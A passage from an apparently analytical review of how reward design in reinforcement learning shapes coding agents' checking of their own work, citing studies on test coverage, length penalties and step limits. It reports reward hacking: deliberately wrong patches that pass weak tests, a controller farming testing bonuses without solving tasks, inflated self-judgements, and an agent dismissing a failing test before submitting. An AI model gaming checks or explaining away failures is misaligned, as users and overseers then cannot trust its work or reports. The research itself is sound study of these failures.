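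Coding agents show a similar pattern. In *LEGO-RL* (2026), the share of groups in which all eight attempts at a task passed rose from 28.3% in the first third of a training run to 39.4% in the last third, while the share in which all eight failed fell from 16.8% to 12.1%. Unanimous groups therefore rose from about 45% of the total to about 52%. *Before the Rollout Ends* found that training with a final verifier had to discard substantially more groups than a method that scored unfinished rollouts with rubrics.

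A method called DAPO avoids wasted updates by discarding silent groups, which have nothing to compare, and sampling other tasks in their place. This requires extra rollouts, and careless passes still go uncorrected. GRPO compensates a little by dividing by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to the rare mixed groups. Bay and Yearick calculate that, for large groups, the same small improvement counts more than twice as much on a task with a 95% pass rate as on one with a 50% pass rate.

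Another approach is to rank the passing attempts. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, had the model being trained compare pairs of its own attempts that had the same test result. Among passing attempts, it was to prefer those that made a targeted fix, avoided unnecessary changes and verified the result. Each attempt then received a small bonus or deduction, always too small to make a failed attempt score higher than a passing one.

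Ranking only the passing attempts raised the accuracy of Qwen3-14B, a small open model, from 31.0% to 32.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects. The share of issues it solved at least once in three attempts fell from 45.0% to 44.0%. Ranking only the failures did better on both measures, at 33.2% and 46.6%.

This is a weak test of whether careless checking survives because groups in which every attempt passes give no training signal. A model that solves about a third of its test issues probably has few such groups in training, so the ranking had little to correct. Benchmark accuracy also would not reflect an improvement on requirements that the tests leave out.

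### When agents write tests, do they pass more often?

The formula implies that checks which rarely change the result also rarely change the reward. The closest evidence comes from Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*. They examined runs by six models on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. All six used the same simple harness, which let the model run shell commands and advised it to test edge cases but left the choice of tests to the model. The researchers counted how often each model wrote at least one new test file:

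| Model | Issues on which it wrote test files | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 wrote test files for only 12 of the 500 issues and solved nearly as many as the leader. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for almost every issue, and its solve rate was 8.4 percentage points lower than GPT-5.2's. The models differ in far more than their testing, so this comparison doesn't show how much the tests contributed, but it does show that writing test files was not necessary for a good score.

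Running more tests was not associated with success either. Among attempts with test files, agents made an average of 6.45 tool calls to run them on issues they failed to solve and 4.82 on issues they solved, probably because agents keep testing when a repair is going badly. If the same holds among attempts at a single task, the training rollouts with the most testing will often be the ones that fail. Over many groups of rollouts, the update should still reflect the effect of testing at a given point in the work, but the negative association between testing and success adds noise.

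The files often printed values instead of testing them in the strict sense. Chen and colleagues counted assertions, which check a result against a condition and raise an error if it does not hold, separately from print statements that only display a value. They left out GPT-5.2 because it had written too few files. The other five models wrote 44,196 such print statements and 8,796 assertions, about five to one. Over half of each model's assertions required one exact value.

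A print statement can be a good check if the agent knows what the value should be and looks at it carefully. But it raises no error when the value is wrong, so whether it exposes a defect depends on how the agent interprets the output, which leaves the agent more room to explain away a bad result. The researchers did not trace which outputs led an agent to change its code, so the count can't show how often agents explained away bad results.

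The second part of the study changed the prompts. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro received an instruction to write at least one new test file. For Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner, the researchers removed the advice about edge cases and told the model not to write new test files or scripts. The agents changed their behaviour on many issues, but none of the differences in issues solved was statistically significant:

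| Model | Instruction | Issues on which it started or stopped writing test files | Change in issues solved | 95% interval, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 0 | −2.8 to +2.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | −5 | −3.4 to +1.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 68.0% | −13 | −6.4 to +1.2 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 74.6% | −9 | −5.8 to +2.2 |

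Writing tests used many more tokens but seemed to bring little benefit. GPT-5.2 produced 19.8% more output tokens when instructed to write tests, but solved 359 issues with or without the instruction. When told not to write tests, Kimi K2 Thinking read 49.0% fewer input tokens and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner read 32.9% fewer. Any length penalty in the training reward would therefore push an agent towards skipping the tests.

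With the new prompt, GPT-5.2 solved 27 issues that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved, so the total stayed the same. The new test files might have saved some repairs (d·f) and spoiled others (h). Ordinary variation between runs could also explain the changes. Chen and colleagues ran each condition only once per issue, so we don't know how many results would change if the original prompt were run again.

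The intervals are also wide compared with the gains that matter for training. The gain in the first worked example was 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points. The interval for Kimi K2 Thinking includes a loss of up to 6.4 points when it stops writing tests, so the tests could have helped by that much. For GPT-5.2, the upper limit of 2.8 points makes a 4.6-point benefit unlikely, but this applies only to new test files added to whatever checking it already did.

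Agents under every prompt in the study could still run the project's own tests or try a line of code directly in the shell. The count of test files includes neither, so GPT-5.2's 2.4% does not measure how often it checked its work. Some runs also used different versions of the harness or accessed the model through a different provider.

The study involved no training, so it cannot show what these models learned from their rewards. At most, it supports the claim that if training tasks resemble these issues, and the tests agents write for them resemble these tests, a reward on final results gives agents little reason to write such test files. Better tests might still have helped.

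### What happens to checking during training

Checks became more common in two published runs of reinforcement learning on coding tasks, which suggests that a reward on final tests can favour checking. LEGO-RL compared 420 rollouts from the start of training with 420 from the end. The share in which the agent ran the test suite rose from 85.0% to 93.6%, and the share in which it reread a file it had edited rose from 73.6% to 98.1%. In *CodeMidas* (2026), the average number of different verification commands after the last edit rose from 2.03 to 2.53, although the change varied across evaluation benchmarks.

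These counts measure whether agents check, not whether the checks could expose a likely defect. In LEGO-RL, the share of rollouts that reproduced the reported failure before editing the code rose only from 6.7% to 11.2%. A test that failed on the old code and passes on the new code is much better evidence of a repair than one that has only ever passed. The agents also got only slightly better at recovering from failed commands. They solved the task despite a failed command in 63.9% of cases at the start of training and 66.8% at the end.

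There is some evidence that training can weaken the judgement that checking depends on. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) tested how well models judged solutions before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. As the models got better at solving problems, they also got better at judging solutions by the final answer alone, but they could get worse at judging them by the full reasoning. The models assessed written solutions rather than testing their own code, so the result bears only indirectly on coding agents. It does suggest that a model can improve at a task without improving at judging work on that task.

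### Where the pressure to check should be weakest

The formula shows why this explanation predicts the weakest checking on easy tasks and on requirements that graders leave out. A check seldom changes the result on an easy task, and checking an omitted requirement cannot raise the reward. If a grader omits a requirement, an agent could have a q near 1 and still deliver faulty work to the user.

An agent that can't see the hidden tests usually can't tell which requirements they cover, so the prediction about omitted requirements needs refining. Suppose a thorough check would expose 40% of defects, but the grader tests for only a quarter of those. Then d falls from 0.4 to 0.1, and the gain, with q held at 0.7, falls from 0.046 to 0.001. If the omissions follow no pattern, the agent has almost no reason to check any requirement thoroughly, including the ones the grader tests. If graders regularly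 omit the same kinds of requirement, such as clear error messages or a usable layout on small screens, the agent could learn to neglect those kinds.

The formula gives much less reason to expect checking to decline during training. When c is zero, only the small risk of spoiling good work discourages checking, so a careless habit from before reinforcement learning would mostly persist. A marked drop in checking would point to another cause, such as a length penalty.

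This explanation fits some observed failures better than others. Claude Fable 5.1 got float sizes wrong in its layout engine, but these sizes follow from a written standard and a program can test them. If the graders in its training had tested such details, thorough checks would have earned more reward on similar tasks. They seem to have done so when Mehta and colleagues trained with hidden tests of each stated requirement. Either Claude Fable 5.1's graders covered less than that, or something other than the final tests kept its checks narrow.

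## Does checking improve when the grader is stricter or rewards the checks?

A grader that tests every requirement penalizes more of the defects that a thorough check might expose, so checking should increase the agent's reward more. Developers can also reward the checks themselves. Experiments with both approaches suggest that outcome-based training doesn't have to make agents careless, and that a reward for checking works only if it depends on what the check can detect.

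### Better checking after training on broad hidden tests

The most detailed case comes from Mehta and colleagues, who work at Surge AI, a company that sells training tasks. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code on 1,700 tasks written by experts. In 1,000 of these the agent changed an existing codebase, and in the other 700 it had to produce something in a command-line environment. The codebase specifications listed their requirements individually, including edge cases, exact interfaces and what had to stay the same. One or more hidden tests covered each stated requirement. The reward, as described earlier, was the share of these tests passed, or zero if existing behaviour broke, so it did not depend on whether the agent tested its own work. (The command-line tasks had no tests of existing behaviour, so only the share counted.)

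One pass through the tasks raised the model's score on all six benchmarks that the researchers tried:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved before | Solved after | 95% interval for the gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 2.5 to 20.8 |
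| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | −3.2 to 42.3 |

Three of the intervals include zero, but the combined improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001, with the two overlapping Terminal-Bench versions counted once). The trained model's median run also fell from 150 steps to 98 on DeepSWE, where tasks involve adding features to existing codebases, and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3. One step can run any number of tests, so shorter runs don't necessarily include less checking.

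To see what had changed, Mehta and colleagues read runs from before and after training on the same tasks. One task, in the web framework FastAPI, listed 20 requirements, including one for two methods on a particular object. The untrained model wrote both functions but put them outside the object, and 16 of 137 tests failed. The trained model put them on the object and passed all 137 tests.

In the task about default values, the untrained model had tested only anonymous functions. The trained model started with the specification's example of a named function, then tried anonymous functions, parameter lists spread over several lines and other variants. Another task was to stop a website's pages from shifting as they loaded, without removing their visible elements. The untrained model stopped the shifting partly by deleting two components, and judged the deletion harmless in its final review.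 Before editing anything, the trained model noted what had to remain.

The last pair comes from the two-dimensional physics problem that the untrained model had treated as one-dimensional. The trained model picked a two-dimensional solution, worked out the input that would produce it, and checked whether its solver recovered that solution. This check exposed an instability before the model submitted. On a SWE-Marathon task, the trained model had to write a decompressor without a reference program, so it first wrote a compressor to generate test files.

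These cases count against blaming outcome-based reward as such, because the checks got better even though the reward came entirely from the end result. The earlier analysis of when a check is worthwhile suggests why. Before training, the median failed DeepSWE run already passed 86% of the tests of requested behaviour, and 84% of failed runs broke nothing that had worked. An agent that fails so narrowly can gain a lot from one more good check, provided the grader tests the requirement the agent missed.

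*CodeMidas* also found an increase in checking with a plain pass-or-fail reward, so partial credit doesn't seem to be necessary. Among rollouts of the same task at the same stage of training, those where the agent wrote and ran its own checks passed 4.2 percentage points more often (95% interval 1.8 to 6.6). This association may not be causal, because an attempt that is going well may leave more room for writing checks. The increase in checking was also small on some outside benchmarks. The average number of different checks after the last edit rose from 0.80 to 0.96 on SWE-Bench Pro and from 0.93 to 0.99 on a benchmark of rebuilding whole programs.

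### What else could explain the improvement

Surge AI's run started from Kimi K2.7 Code, a finished coding model. Its developer, Moonshot AI, had used reinforcement learning on the earlier Kimi K2 and probably did so again. The narrow tests that the model wrote at the start of the run may therefore have come from, or at least survived, earlier outcome-based training with weaker graders. If so, the run supports a more limited form of the final-tests explanation, in which a model learns to check narrowly when the final tests have gaps, and fuller tests correct this.

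The choice of runs is a bigger problem, because Mehta and colleagues concentrated on tasks that the model failed before training and passed afterwards. Results vary between runs even without training. The untrained model solved 26.5% of DeepSWE in Surge AI's own run and 31.0% on the public leaderboard. If the untrained model were run twice, it would also fail some tasks in one run and pass them in the other, and the passing attempts would usually look more careful. Tasks that the model solved before training and failed afterwards would have been a useful control. We also can't tell from the selected pairs how often either model tested narrowly.

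Mehta and colleagues also trained only one model with one reward, and had no comparison run with, for example, half the hidden tests removed or a pass-or-fail reward. The broad tests may have improved the checking, but so may the partial credit, the zero for broken behaviour, the detailed specifications or more practice. Surge AI also has a commercial reason to credit its tasks.

I still put some weight on the run, because this reward should favour the behaviours that improved, and because scores rose on benchmarks released after the company had collected its training data. The run is fairly good evidence that an outcome reward can coexist with better checking, but much weaker evidence that broad tests caused the improvement.

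### How often do training tests accept wrong code?

Surge AI's experts wrote tests for each requirement, but many training sets reuse the tests that programmers added when they fixed a bug. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often such tests accept wrong code. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write patches that were meant to be wrong but still pass, then ran each task's tests on them. At least one such patch passed on 14 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified (28.5%). On R2E-Gym, a collection built for training, one passed on 4 of 16 usable tasks (25%), although the model had only one try at each. With only 16 tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 50%.

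A much larger audit found a similar rate. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started from 17,861 tasks whose tests failed on the original code and passed on the reference fix. This is the usual condition for admitting a task to a training set, but it doesn't guarantee that the tests match the instructions, as *The Verification Horizon* (2026) points out. On 5,351 of the tasks (30.0%), a plausible but wrong patch, written from the issue text alone, earned full reward. A language model carried out the audit, so some of these patches may have been correct.

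Rajan's patches were deliberate attacks, and an honest agent might rarely benefit from the same gaps. To test this, Rajan looked at 134 past submissions to SWE-bench Verified. The submitted systems solved the flagged tasks 14.1 percentage points more often than other tasks that developers had rated equally hard. This suggests that honest agents do benefit, but all 14 flagged tasks came from two projects, and something else about those projects could explain part of the difference.

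Other tests have the opposite fault and require behaviour that isn't in the instructions. Liu and colleagues found 1,233 tasks with such tests and rewrote their instructions. Under the original instructions, an agent could check its work against everything it had been told and still fail.

Adding tests to close the gaps is hard. On 11 weak tasks, Rajan had a model write extra tests to catch the wrong patches, and a model judge predicted, without running them, whether each test would do so. The judge's verdicts implied that 10 of the 11 tasks were now sound. Rajan then ran eight of the approved tests. One worked as intended, six failed on the reference solution, and the last could not run where the procedure had placed it. One of the six required a function to decode HTML symbols when the function is supposed to encode them.

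Rajan's remedy was to run every new test on the reference solution first and discard any that failed. This removed 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result (61.9%). With retries for the discarded tests, the procedure repaired 9 of the 11 tasks, and Rajan estimated that it would have repaired only 3 without retries. Training with the 65 bad tests would have penalised correct solutions. This may discourage checking more than a gap in the tests does, because an agent that finds and fixes a real defect could still lose the reward.

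### Does training on stricter tests help?

Rajan trained no models, but identified the missing experiment, which is to train on repaired and unrepaired tasks with everything else equal. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, ran a small version and registered the analysis in advance. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write short Python functions for 250 tasks. One arm rewarded the model for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 per task. Zhang trained each arm five times and scored both on new problems with the larger kind of test set.

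The model trained on stricter tests finished only 0.20 percentage points ahead (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). The weaker tests did reward wrong programs. Of the rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, nearly half were wrong, and the rest failed because of quirks in the tests. But the share of rewarded programs that were wrong was about the same at the start and end of training, and the untrained model already made the same errors. Results were broadly similar for two other small models.

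So training with an incomplete test suite doesn't necessarily make a model write worse code. However, the experiment provides little evidence about checking, because the model wrote one function and submitted it without running anything.

Other comparisons favour stricter tests. Liu and colleagues found that strengthening the weak tests improved results on new tasks, even though the model appeared to master fewer of its training tasks. *CodeContests+* (2025) reports that better tests helped when training a 32-billion-parameter model on programming problems. In *CodeMidas*, training on 5,545 filtered tasks produced higher scores than training on about 8,000 unfiltered ones, by 4.6 percentage points on DeepSWE and 0.6 on SWE-Bench Pro. The filtering also removed broken environments and tasks that were too easy or too hard, so better tests account for only part of the gain.

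All these comparisons measure how many problems a model solves, so they do not show whether stricter tests made the agent check its work more carefully or just write better code on the first attempt.

### Rewards for checking, and checks done for show

A developer could reward good checking directly, with a bonus for running a test or writing a new one, instead of relying on the final tests to reward it indirectly. This is called a process reward because it rewards steps taken along the way. But the bonus may measure something easier than useful checking, and the agent would then learn to do the easier thing.

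In an extreme case, students at Stanford University ran a small project in which they trained a tiny controller, with about 7,000 parameters, to choose the next action in a repair task, such as editing, writing a test, running the tests or stopping. A fixed language model did the actual coding. The controller earned a reward of 1 for stopping with all visible tests passing, plus small bonuses, including 0.02 for the first test run after an edit, 0.05 for a valid new test and 0.10 for a new test that caught an existing bug.

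In all five training runs, the final controller solved none of the 29 evaluation problems. It ran the tests on 31% of its steps and chose to stop on 4%. A controller trained on the final result, with a small penalty for tokens and test runs, ran the tests on 8% of its steps and chose to stop on 19%. In four of the five runs, the controller solved most of its test problems early in training and then collapsed. This happened even though the students had limited the bonus for running tests so that the controller couldn't collect it repeatedly without editing.

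The controller would have earned more by fixing the bug, collecting the bonuses and then stopping, so its failure also reflects how poorly such a small network learned. I don't expect a large language model to fail in quite this way, but the same reward would also let a larger model collect bonuses for testing without finishing the job.

Language-model training can also magnify a small bonus. Suppose each test run adds 0.05 to the reward, and all eight rollouts of a task pass the final tests. Four of them also ran one trivial test, so they receive 1.05 while the others receive 1.00. The mean is 1.025 and the standard deviation is 0.025. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1. The trivial test gets as much credit as a correct solution would get in a group where half the rollouts failed.

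Suppose instead that half the rollouts pass and half fail, with trivial tests equally common in both halves. The standard deviation is about 0.5, and the bonus moves an advantage by only 0.1. In the unanimous group, making the bonus smaller doesn't help, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the reduction. Some recipes, including the one in *CodeMidas*, skip that division, so a small bonus stays small. The division can also be useful, because groups in which every rollout passes normally provide no training signal, and a bonus for useful checks would give them one.

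Paying for test coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, is a little better than paying for test runs. But *CVeDRL* (2026) found that a reward proportional to coverage led a model to test ordinary inputs and overlook many boundary conditions. Its remedy was a curve that rises steeply near full coverage:

r = (e^(αc) − 1) / (e^α − 1)

Here c is the coverage and α sets how steep the curve is. With α = 3, going from 90% to 100% coverage adds 0.27 to the reward, versus 0.10 under the proportional version. The model then put more effort into code that was hard to reach. Coverage still measures only which code ran, so a script that calls every function and prints the results can have full coverage without being able to fail. Coding agents already write far more print statements than assertions.

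Rewarding an agent for reviewing its own work has a similar weakness. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, had an agent submit a patch and then audit it up to three times, revising it if necessary. Between 78% and 85% of the audits changed no code. The agent solved 184 of 500 issues, compared with 189 in a run with a single attempt. Some of the patches were already correct, but most were not. A reward for each audit would have rewarded every audit, whether or not it changed the code.

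### Rewarding correct verdicts and forecasts

A check should end in a verdict on whether the work is right, and a trainer who knows the true answer can reward a correct verdict. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) makes this a separate training task, in which the model reads a problem and one of its own answers and is rewarded for correctly judging whether the answer is right. *Trust, But Verify* (2025) trains the model to solve a problem and verify its own solution in the same round of training. Its stated target is superficial self-reflection, which is close to perfunctory verification.

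A reward for judging answers correctly is harder to game than a reward for the number of checks, but if 90% of a model's answers are right, it can still earn 90% of the available reward by approving everything. A trainer can avoid this by giving correct and incorrect answers equal total weight, so that approving everything scores no better than chance.

The model's verdict on its own work also needs to be checked against something outside the model. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) studied a model whose judgements of its own work supplied the reward, and found that the judgements became too permissive and inflated the reward unless the training explicitly prevented it. Even with true labels, learning to judge a finished answer doesn't teach a coding agent to choose a test that could prove its code wrong.

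*ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to agents that run code. Before each action, the agent writes down what it expects to happen, including whether a test will pass or fail, and whether it trusts this forecast. The software then runs the action and compares the result with the forecast. The agent receives a reward for trusting a correct forecast, a penalty for trusting a wrong one, and a small fixed penalty for declining to trust the forecast. The method scores these decisions only when a check produces a clear pass or fail.

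The size of the penalty sets how confident the agent should be before it trusts a forecast. If the reward for being right is α and the target accuracy is q*, the penalty is

γ = α · q* / (1 − q*)

With a target of 75%, for example, the penalty for a wrong forecast is three times the reward for a right one. Trusting a forecast then increases the average reward only if the forecast is more than 75% likely to be right.

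The study's largest model, with 32 billion parameters, solved 57.2% of SWE-bench Verified when trained with forecasts and extra credit for individual steps. A matched model trained by outcome-based reinforcement learning without forecasts solved 51.0%. Training with forecasts but without the extra credit gave 54.2%. The share of correct forecasts rose from 44% to 69% during training.

Writing a forecast might make agents less likely to explain away the warnings they see, because a failed test then contradicts the agent's own prediction. In one example, which the researchers picked as an illustration, an agent trained without forecasts had to fix a crash in a Python web library. Its edit failed under Python 3, but the agent dismissed the failure as outside the scope of the issue and submitted the edit. The agent trained with forecasts recognised that the problem was specific to Python 2 and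 chose a fix that worked in both versions.

The method might not fix narrow tests, because an agent could improve its forecast accuracy by running trivial checks that can't fail and predicting that they will pass. The reward for solving the task discourages this, and the higher solve rate suggests that the agent did not come to rely mostly on trivial checks. But neither the solve rate nor the forecast accuracy shows whether the tests became better at exposing defects.

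### Crediting only tests that detect faulty code

A more direct defence is to run the agent's test on code known to be wrong. The test earns credit only if it fails on that code and passes on a correct solution, so tests that always pass or always fail earn nothing.

*ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained one agent to write tests this way and a second to repair the code. The test writer never sees the repair, and the repairer can't change the test. In one example from Django, the code had to raise an error if a setting had the wrong type. The first repair checked the type only when the setting was not empty, so an empty list raised no error. A separately written test happened to use an empty list and exposed the mistake. An agent that overlooked this case while writing the repair could easily have overlooked it in its own test.

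A test earned nothing unless it failed on the original code and passed on the reference fix. Tests that met this condition earned 0.2, 0.5 or 1, depending on how well they distinguished correct from incorrect patches among up to eight others. Correct and incorrect patches counted equally, so a test could not score well by passing every patch. The test writer never saw the reference fix or the labels.

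With this reward, following a stage of imitating a stronger model, the share of issues for which the agent wrote a valid test rose from 22.2% to 62.2%. Imitation alone had brought it to 39.6%. To see whether better tests led to better repairs, Tao and colleagues kept the same untrained repairer and changed only the source of its tests:

| Source of the test | Issues solved on SWE-bench Verified |
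|---|---|
| No separate test | 61.2% |
| The same model, untrained | 57.3% |
| The same model, trained to write tests | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6, a stronger model | 65.3% |
| One of the benchmark's own hidden tests | 69.4% |

Tests written by the untrained model did more harm than good, because the repairer changed its code to satisfy mistaken requirements. Rewarding this model just for testing more could therefore have lowered its success rate. The table may also help explain why instructions to write more tests made so little difference in earlier experiments, since the harm from bad tests can offset the gains from good ones.

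Mohsin and colleagues had one agent write both a patch and a test for each issue, as in most coding tools, and compared several rewards from the same starting point. The training software makes wrong variants of the patch, for instance by altering a boundary or reversing a condition, and uses the benchmark's own tests to confirm that they are wrong. The agent's test earns credit for each variant it detects and loses credit for accepting a wrong patch or rejecting a correct one.

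Several rules make it harder to earn the reward with perfunctory tests. A test has to run the lines that the patch changed, and only a failed assertion counts as a detection, not a crash. When the researchers counted crashes as detections, the agent solved 39.6% of new issues instead of 43.0%. Assertions that detect the same variant share the credit, so repeating a test adds little. A correct patch always earns more than an incorrect one, however good the accompanying test. This rule prevents the failure of the Stanford controller, in which testing displaced the task.

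The comparison also included an arm with no reward for the test, which makes it the most direct evidence here on what a final result alone teaches about checking:

| Reward, all from the same starting model | New issues solved | Accepted patches that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 35.2% | 26.8% |
| Correct patch only | 39.6% | 28.5% |
| Correct patch, plus detecting wrong variants | 40.7% | 38.4% |
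| The same, with extra credit for the assertions that detected them | 43.0% | 41.7% |

The outcome reward made the agent better at repairs but barely made its verdicts more reliable. The full reward, which also rewarded the tests, improved both. The outcome reward did somewhat better on a fixed collection of patches, where it raised the share of wrong patches that the agent's tests rejected from 73.0% to 78.0%. The full reward raised that share to 87.4%. The outcome reward alone produced about a third of the full reward's gain in this experiment, which fits a weak pressure towards better checking rather than against it.

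Before any training, the median test contained no assertions. After the full training, it contained 11, although it was shorter. The tests written after training were useful even without the better patches. When Mohsin and colleagues paired them with the original, untrained repairer, the share of issues solved rose from 31.9% to 36.5%.

Mohsin and colleagues' results may differ from Surge AI's because of the graders. Mohsin and colleagues took their outcome reward from the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which Rajan's audit found gaps, while Surge AI's tests covered every stated requirement. But the two groups also started from very different models and measured checking differently, so only a run that varied test coverage directly could show whether the graders explain the difference.

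An agent rewarded for writing tests that detect faulty code may learn to catch artificial bugs better than real ones. After training, the tests rejected 91% of wrong variants made by familiar methods but only 74% of the mistakes that other models had made naturally. Giving more weight to the tests can also hurt the repairs. When Mohsin and colleagues reduced the weight on a correct patch, the share of accepted patches that were correct rose to 43.2%, but the agent solved only 38.9% of new issues.

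The method also needs a trusted way to tell correct code from incorrect code during training, which is easiest to provide for small repairs to existing code. For a large new program, a trainer would first have to write the broad tests that were missing.

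## Do limits on steps and tokens cut checking short?

An agent short of tokens, steps or time may skip thorough tests however strict its grader is. The agent may reach a limit during the run before it has tested its work. A limit or length penalty during training may also leave it with a habit of stopping early, which persists even when it has a larger budget. Finally, the product built around the model may include a prompt instruction to be brief or a setting that reduces how much the model reasons.

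Hard limits, length penalties and requests for brevity all affect the end of a run most. A hard limit removes whatever the agent has not yet done. A length penalty or a request for brevity discourages whatever seems dispensable, which can include another test once the code is written. Checking tends to come late. In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small coding agent at Microsoft and found that 41 to 42% of its verification calls fell in the last fifth of its runs during training. The pattern was much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, where the last fifth held about 24% of these calls, barely more than the 20% an even spread would give.

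### Do agents run out of room?

Limits on steps and tokens cut some checking short, but many poorly checked runs end before reaching them. In Multi-step SWE, Zeng and colleagues found that most failed steps left much of their time unused. Smyth and colleagues asked agents to review sets of files that fitted inside each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. In 67.9% of runs, the agent still saw no distinctive line from at least one of the files.

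Agents also leave tool calls unused. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) allowed a web-search agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 100 searches and 100 page visits per question. It used an average of 14.2 searches and 1.4 visits. Raising both limits from 30 to 100 added only about half a search per question. The agent usually stopped because it judged its answer sufficient or had got stuck.

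A few cases are harder to classify. In one SWE-Marathon run that Desai and colleagues describe, an agent writing a C compiler was near the end of its budget when 778 of 780 visible tests passed. It submitted the compiler as final and received no reward because the other two tests failed. The agent submitted before time ran out, but having little time left may have influenced its decision.

Unused room counts strongly against a limit that binds during the run, but hardly at all against a habit learned in training.

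### What a length penalty charges for a final test

Developers have good reasons to penalise length. Long rollouts use a lot of compute, and a pass-or-fail reward gives a solution that took 200 steps the same score as one that took 20. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) lists "repeated validation" among the unnecessary steps that such a reward allows. Some of that validation probably is unnecessary, but a penalty on total length applies equally to useful tests.

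Kim and colleagues published the penalty they used. A successful rollout that finishes within its limits earns

R = 1 if n ≤ N

R = 1 − α · ln(n/N) if n > N

Here n is the number of tokens the agent generated, N is the number it can generate without penalty, and α sets the strength of the penalty. A failed rollout gets zero reward whatever its length.

The earlier example of a useful check raised the chance of passing from 70% to 74.6%. Suppose that N is 10,000, α is 0.3, the agent has used 16,000 tokens when it finishes its draft, and the check takes another 4,000 (all illustrative values). The expected rewards are

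without the check: 0.70 × (1 − 0.3 · ln 1.6) ≈ 0.601

with the check: 0.746 × (1 − 0.3 · ln 2) ≈ 0.591

The check would save 4.6 rollouts in every 100, but it lowers the expected reward by 0.010. Most of the added length penalty falls on drafts that were already correct, which the check makes longer but no better. With these numbers, the check lowers the expected reward whenever α exceeds about 0.24. An equally effective check that took only 1,000 tokens would still raise the expected reward, by 0.026, so the penalty also encourages checks that use fewer tokens.

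Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a different formula, from a coding agent that the company sells:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

The constants k and q set the curve, and x is a weighted total of thinking tokens, tool-call tokens, tool output, final-message tokens, tool calls and turns. A test run therefore adds to x through both the call and its output. Kim and colleagues' formula counts only the agent's own tokens and excludes test output.

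Both penalty curves flatten as runs get longer. In the example above, the 4,000-token check lowers a passing rollout's reward by 0.067 if the draft took 16,000 tokens, but by only 0.029 if it took 40,000. The penalties therefore discourage checks most on short tasks, unlike hard limits, which mainly affect checks on long ones. Cursor chose this shape so that the model would be quick on easy requests and think longer on hard ones.

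When every rollout in a group passes, the rewards differ only because of the length penalty. Dividing by their standard deviation then magnifies even a tiny penalty, just as it magnifies a tiny bonus for testing. Cursor dropped the division for this reason. Kim and colleagues kept it but discarded groups in which every rollout had the same result before the penalty was applied.

### What happens when a training rollout hits its limit

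A hard limit on steps or tokens can discourage checking even without a length penalty. Suppose the same check has a one-in-ten chance of making a rollout hit the limit. If a rollout that the limit cuts off scores zero, the expected reward falls from 0.70 without the check to 0.746 × 0.9, or about 0.67, with it. Kim and colleagues gave half credit when a truncated rollout had already solved the task. Under that rule, the expected reward with the check rises to about 0.71, slightly above the 0.70 without it.

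Liu and colleagues use a harsher recipe in *Arctic-SWE*. They score a rollout at −1 if the limit cuts a response off partway through, and at 0 if the agent uses up its turns without fixing the bug, because they wanted to penalize broken output more than a failure to fix the bug. This gives the agent a strong incentive to avoid long responses near the limit.

One proposed remedy is to leave truncated rollouts out of the update, so that the agent neither gains nor loses from them. The results are mixed:

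- *SWE-Master* (2026) tried this on a coding agent and saw the reward fall until training collapsed. Its own reward design kept training stable, and the agent's runs grew longer.
- *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which many legitimate rollouts were long. Leaving them out left too few in each group to compare, and learning stopped. The fix was to raise the limit.
- Cursor saw no benefit in small trials and kept the truncated rollouts in.

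*ScienceIDE* (2026) never punishes a truncated rollout directly, but its method still rewards finishing within the limit. It leaves truncated rollouts out of the update but counts their rewards in the group's average. Suppose the limit cuts off four of eight rollouts, which score zero, and three of the other four pass. The average is then 0.375. Before any division by the standard deviation, each pass gets a credit of 0.625 and the one failure gets -0.375, so the finished rollouts get a total credit of 1.5. If the average covered only finished rollouts, it would be 0.75 and their credits would sum to zero.

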